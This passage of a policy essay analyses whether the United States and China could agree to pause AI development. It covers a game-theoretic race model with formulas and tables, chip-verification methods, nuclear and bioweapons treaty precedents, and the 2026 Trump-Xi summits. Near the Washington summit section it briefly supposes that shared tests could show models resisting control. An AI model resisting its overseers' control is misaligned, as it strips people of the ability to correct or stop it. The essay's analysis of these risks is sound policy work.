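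MAIM mainly addresses the second kind of attack, by a follower that fears the leader. But a state that already has AGI could also have an opportunity to attack, with better weapons and intelligence than a rival that has not yet caught up. The United States had a similar opportunity while it alone had the atomic bomb. Some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but their government did not start one.

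The likelihood of an attack depends a lot on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. If they convince officials that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may make an attack more likely, but if they say little, officials may be unprepared when AGI arrives.

Some American analysts already want the government to plan for a possible attack on Chinese AI projects. In August 2026 a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes urged Washington to run an exercise to work out at what point it might act against a Chinese AGI project, and how. Stokes wants officials to consider options ranging from diplomacy and spying to strikes on Chinese data centres, and to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres over how China might use them in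 future would be extremely reckless. An exercise could persuade officials that Hartung is right. But the report is public, and it gives Chinese officials a reason to hide or fortify their most important projects.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable. They draw on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear balance more stable. An attacker gains little from striking an industry that can absorb the damage and carry on. Mazarr would have the United States disperse and harden its data centres, and agree with its rivals not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants it to keep investing in AI and gathering intelligence, so that it is less likely to panic about falling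 behind.

This reverses one of the conditions for MAIM, that states leave their projects open to attack. Resilient data centres make a nervous rival less tempted to launch a surprise attack, but they also protect a state that is trying to dominate the others. If AI progress is gradual, resilience looks safer. The case for it is weaker if one state could pull far ahead within months, because its rivals would then have few ways to stop it short of war.

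Mazarr admits that the two governments don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. The promise he wants is hardest to believe in the case Fearon describes, because a state with superintelligence could break it safely. A state could make the promise more convincing by leaving its rival's nuclear deterrent alone and not using new AI abilities to coerce others.

Abecassis suggests setting limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or on how many of them a state gathers in one place. Rivals can count chip factories and large data centres more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Earlier limits would also give governments years to respond to a violation, though everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments could try to impose these limits by threat, or agree on them and let inspectors check compliance.

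## Can rival states agree to slow down and check each other?

An agreement to slow down lasts only if each government would rather keep it than break it. Critics of a pause say no government would, because a state that stops while its rival carries on falls behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to argue that a pause can serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers who wrote it work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

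### When would a state choose to stop?

In the model, a leader and a follower each choose once, either to pause or to race to superintelligence. If a state that paused wins anyway, its AI is completely safe. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. Four things affect the choice:

- The capability gap determines how likely the leader is to win if both states do the same thing.
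- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. At *C* = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, works like luck. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's odds.

In Armstrong's model, a disaster was never worse than defeat by a hated rival. Here *C* has no upper limit.

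Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing. A state prefers a joint pause to racing alone if *C* is at least (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))*q* − 1. It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is at least (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1. The table shows the outcomes for *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The 28% and 12% in its first column are two of the earlier estimates of China's chance of being first.

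| Follower's chance of winning | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 28% | *C* below 2.7 | 2.7 to 4.5 | never | above 4.5 |
| 12% | *C* below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

If the two states are evenly matched and think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, each will pause as long as it expects the other to. If they think it would be ten times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. A leader with an 88% chance of winning gains little by racing, so it may pause alone. The follower can then raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and it will race unless it fears a catastrophe enough to pause too.

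Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or luck matters more, as in the earlier race models. For evenly matched states, cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers the two limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

In practice, the outcome depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this estimate is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. But Trump revoked Biden's order, and in September 2026 he called fears about AI a hoax. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good. In the model, the public's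 estimate of *C* matters only if it changes the government's.

### How far can we trust the model?

The 15% is a judgement rather than a survey result. Roussel and colleagues note that the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about that bad. They also note that an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these figures measures how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave the same boost in speed, evenly matched states would need a *C* of 6.8 before trust could sustain a pause, and 32 before either would stop alone.

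The yes-or-no choice between pausing and racing matters even more. Roussel and colleagues defend it by arguing that governments choose between broad policies, though they admit that a third option, continuing with more safety work, would be more realistic. Washington's voluntary 30-day review of new models, for example, is neither a pause nor an all-out race.

If the same formulas let evenly matched states choose any level of safety, a joint pause would no longer hold at *C* = 3. Each state could gain by cutting its safety by two percentage points, the other would respond, and the cuts would continue until the risk reached 20%. A full pause would hold only if *C* were at least 4, compared with 1.6 in the original model. An agreement therefore has to deal with small violations as well as open racing.

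The model also doesn't let states react to each other, as they could with inspections. Suppose *C* is 1, which is too low for evenly matched states to keep a pause on trust alone. A joint pause is worth 0.50 to each state, racing alone 0.57, and a joint race 0.28. If inspectors catch a state cheating early enough for the other to start racing too, the cheater gets 0.28 rather than 0.57. Cheating is then worse than pausing once inspectors have about a 24% chance of catching it in time. If the states ignored every harm from a catastrophe except the lost prize (*C* = 0), inspectors would need a 72% chance. Governments that fear losing control of AI can therefore accept much weaker inspections than governments that don't.

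### What would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each state has, where they are, what they are computing and what its researchers are working on. No single method covers all of this:

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | How many chips a state says it has, and where | Anything the state leaves out |
| Satellite images, power use and trade records | Large data centres and chip factories | What the chips are doing, and small or well-hidden sites |
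| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Sites the inspectors don't know about |
| Records made by chips, or by devices attached to them | How large a training run is, and whether it matches the developer's account | Chips without the devices, and skilful tampering |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small groups that keep quiet |

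Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how records from chips could expose a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer would keep its data and a log of the training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints, and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same weights. If 1% of a state's chips were working on a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

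Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, and estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China differ almost fourfold. An agreement would have to start with a count of chips, which neither government can make today, and Beijing would have to declare chips that it should not have under American law. It might refuse unless Washington promised not to punish the companies that hold them.

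Inspections could also expose secrets. A Chinese inspector inside an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models, and an American inspector might find out what the Chinese army runs on its chips. Rerunning the training inside a sealed facility that both governments have examined would reduce this danger. But both would have to trust the facility's equipment, and most of the world's best chips are American designs.

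#### How long would the tools take?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that cheated would have to get past all six. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, together they would have an 88% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on such a system, but much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

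Governments that wanted to could start checking each other within months, using declarations, satellites and human inspectors. Features built into chips would take much longer, because designing and producing a new chip usually takes two or three years and the old chips stay in use. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, chips with the new features would supply half of it one year after they went on sale and seven eighths after three years. The seven-eighths point would be five or six years from now, later than the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI. An agreement made soon would therefore have to rely on people and on devices added to existing chips.

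#### Better methods and limits on compute

Most proposals limit the compute in a training run because inspectors can measure it. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations and make states register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so inspectors could safely ignore smaller groups. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach it in seven hours, so monthly inspections would come far too late. The largest sites would need constant monitoring or would have to switch off most of their chips.

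Better training methods gradually weaken any such limit. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, more than three times MIRI's limit. At the estimated rate of progress, a developer could have trained an equally good model within the limit by about February 2026.

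Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to shut down more ordinary computing each time. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, as MIRI proposes. Such a restriction is much harder to verify than a chip count, because a few researchers with modest computers can work out a new method. Enforcing it would mean watching what scientists read, write and discuss. Having fewer chips for experiments would probably slow this research too, though nobody knows by how much.

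### Two precedents

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Each country's inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice, and for 13 years continuously monitored the gates of one of its missile factories. The treaty worked for about two decades, until Russia allegedly built a forbidden missile. It collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew over the alleged violation.

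The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning a whole category of weapons, but it had no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

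In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Some Soviet officials had assumed that the United States was cheating too, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to confirm that it had closed its own programme.

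Large AI projects are more like the missiles, because they need big buildings, a lot of power and chips that come from very few factories. Research into better algorithms is closer to biology, where a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons. An agreement that covered only chips might therefore work for some years and then fail as algorithms improved. Limiting chips could also harm hospitals, banks and shops, whereas the two countries could destroy their missiles without affecting any of these.

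### What have people proposed?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how governments would check on each other. It is also unclear when an ordinary project to improve a model would become an attempt to build superintelligence.

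MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a treaty to answer those questions. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked chips, gathered them in monitored sites, and restricted AI training and research. The limit on training would rule out models far weaker than superintelligence, because MIRI doubts anyone can tell exactly where the danger begins. MIRI believes the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it immediately, but admits they lacked the political will and that later advances could make it less effective. Members could act against countries that stayed outside, which brings back the dangers of sabotage and preventive attack.

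The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040. A date is easier to understand than a scientific consensus, and it lets a government tell voters that the wait will end. But alignment researchers might finish early or still be stuck in 2040. Training methods could also improve during a long delay. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept halving every eight months, it would fall more than 700,000-fold in 13 years, and a training run that now takes 100,000 chips could fit on one. A delay that long would probably require some control over research or over the chips that ordinary people own.

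Rival states could try to end the race by building one system together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international body with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Its members would see one another's work, so they would no longer need to guess how far the others had got. They would still need inspectors to look for secret projects elsewhere, and an agreement on who controlled the finished system. A small group that took control of the consortium would have no competitors to stop it.

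The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. China would face a similar problem if an American company kept its best model until the inspections worked.

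### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up anything it wanted, and neither can check that the other complies. The agreement might make an accidental nuclear war less likely, but it does not reduce the reward for winning an AI race.

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the second meeting, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared Beijing was gaining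 the upper hand. A government that sees an offer of talks as a sign of weakness is less likely to respond with restraint.

#### The Washington summit

In Washington that September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents count or what each government has to report.

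The channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If a stray American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick call from Washington could help. Officials would be more likely to believe the call if they already knew one another. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before a crisis. But in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a phone line changes neither the winner's advantage nor the harm a catastrophe would do.

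The dialogue could do more to change incentives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and both saw models resist control, both governments might raise their estimates of *C*. Shared tests could also build the trust needed for a pause. But reassuring results could make racing look safer than it is.

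#### Trump's refusal

On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Asked about working with China on AI, he said he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but said it must not drift towards global governance.

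In the model, being ahead is a reason to want a joint pause. A leader with an 88% chance of winning would prefer a joint pause to racing alone even if *C* were zero, because the pause would preserve its odds and remove the 15% risk. Trump's position makes more sense if China would use the pause to catch up by making chips, smuggling them or copying American models. An easily verified agreement that capped each country's chips would address that worry, but one that only stopped new training runs would not.

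American companies have also tried some restraint. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was slowing its development too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). These are the closest real examples of a leader pausing alone, but they commit neither government, and the companies can reverse them whenever they choose.

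#### Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement at one point as covering any military decision and at another as covering only major operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

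The agreement could stop an automated system from starting a battle by mistake if both countries kept to it. It would do little to reduce the winner's advantage, because a general who approves each strike can still use AI to find the targets, plan the campaign and design the weapons. It is also harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a human can approve a machine's recommendations without really considering them.

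Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. In the model, a longer American lead can turn a pause that depends on trust into one that only the leader keeps. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, a longer lead can instead make a joint pause easier. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that staying ahead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi risks little by supporting cooperation while Washington refuses it, so his support doesn't show what limits China would accept.

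### Could other countries help?

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could warn everyone of a dangerous model sooner, but the call gives a racing state no new reason to stop.

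Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. An international body could supply inspectors whom the United States and China trusted more than each other's, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. But it could not make either country accept inspections, since both have a veto in the Security Council.

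The G20, a group of large economies, offers another route, though its current host, the United States, opposes using it that way. Its leaders' summit was set for 14 and 15 December in Miami (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026), and Trump said Xi would attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Before the summit, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In September the group agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation and investment (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026).

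The best chance of progress in Miami may be outside the G20's own agenda. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), which they could use to define an AI incident or to begin exchanging chip counts. Britain presents itself as an honest broker and wants to use its own G20 presidency to secure a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). It could help design the inspections, but the signatures that matter most are those of the United States and China.
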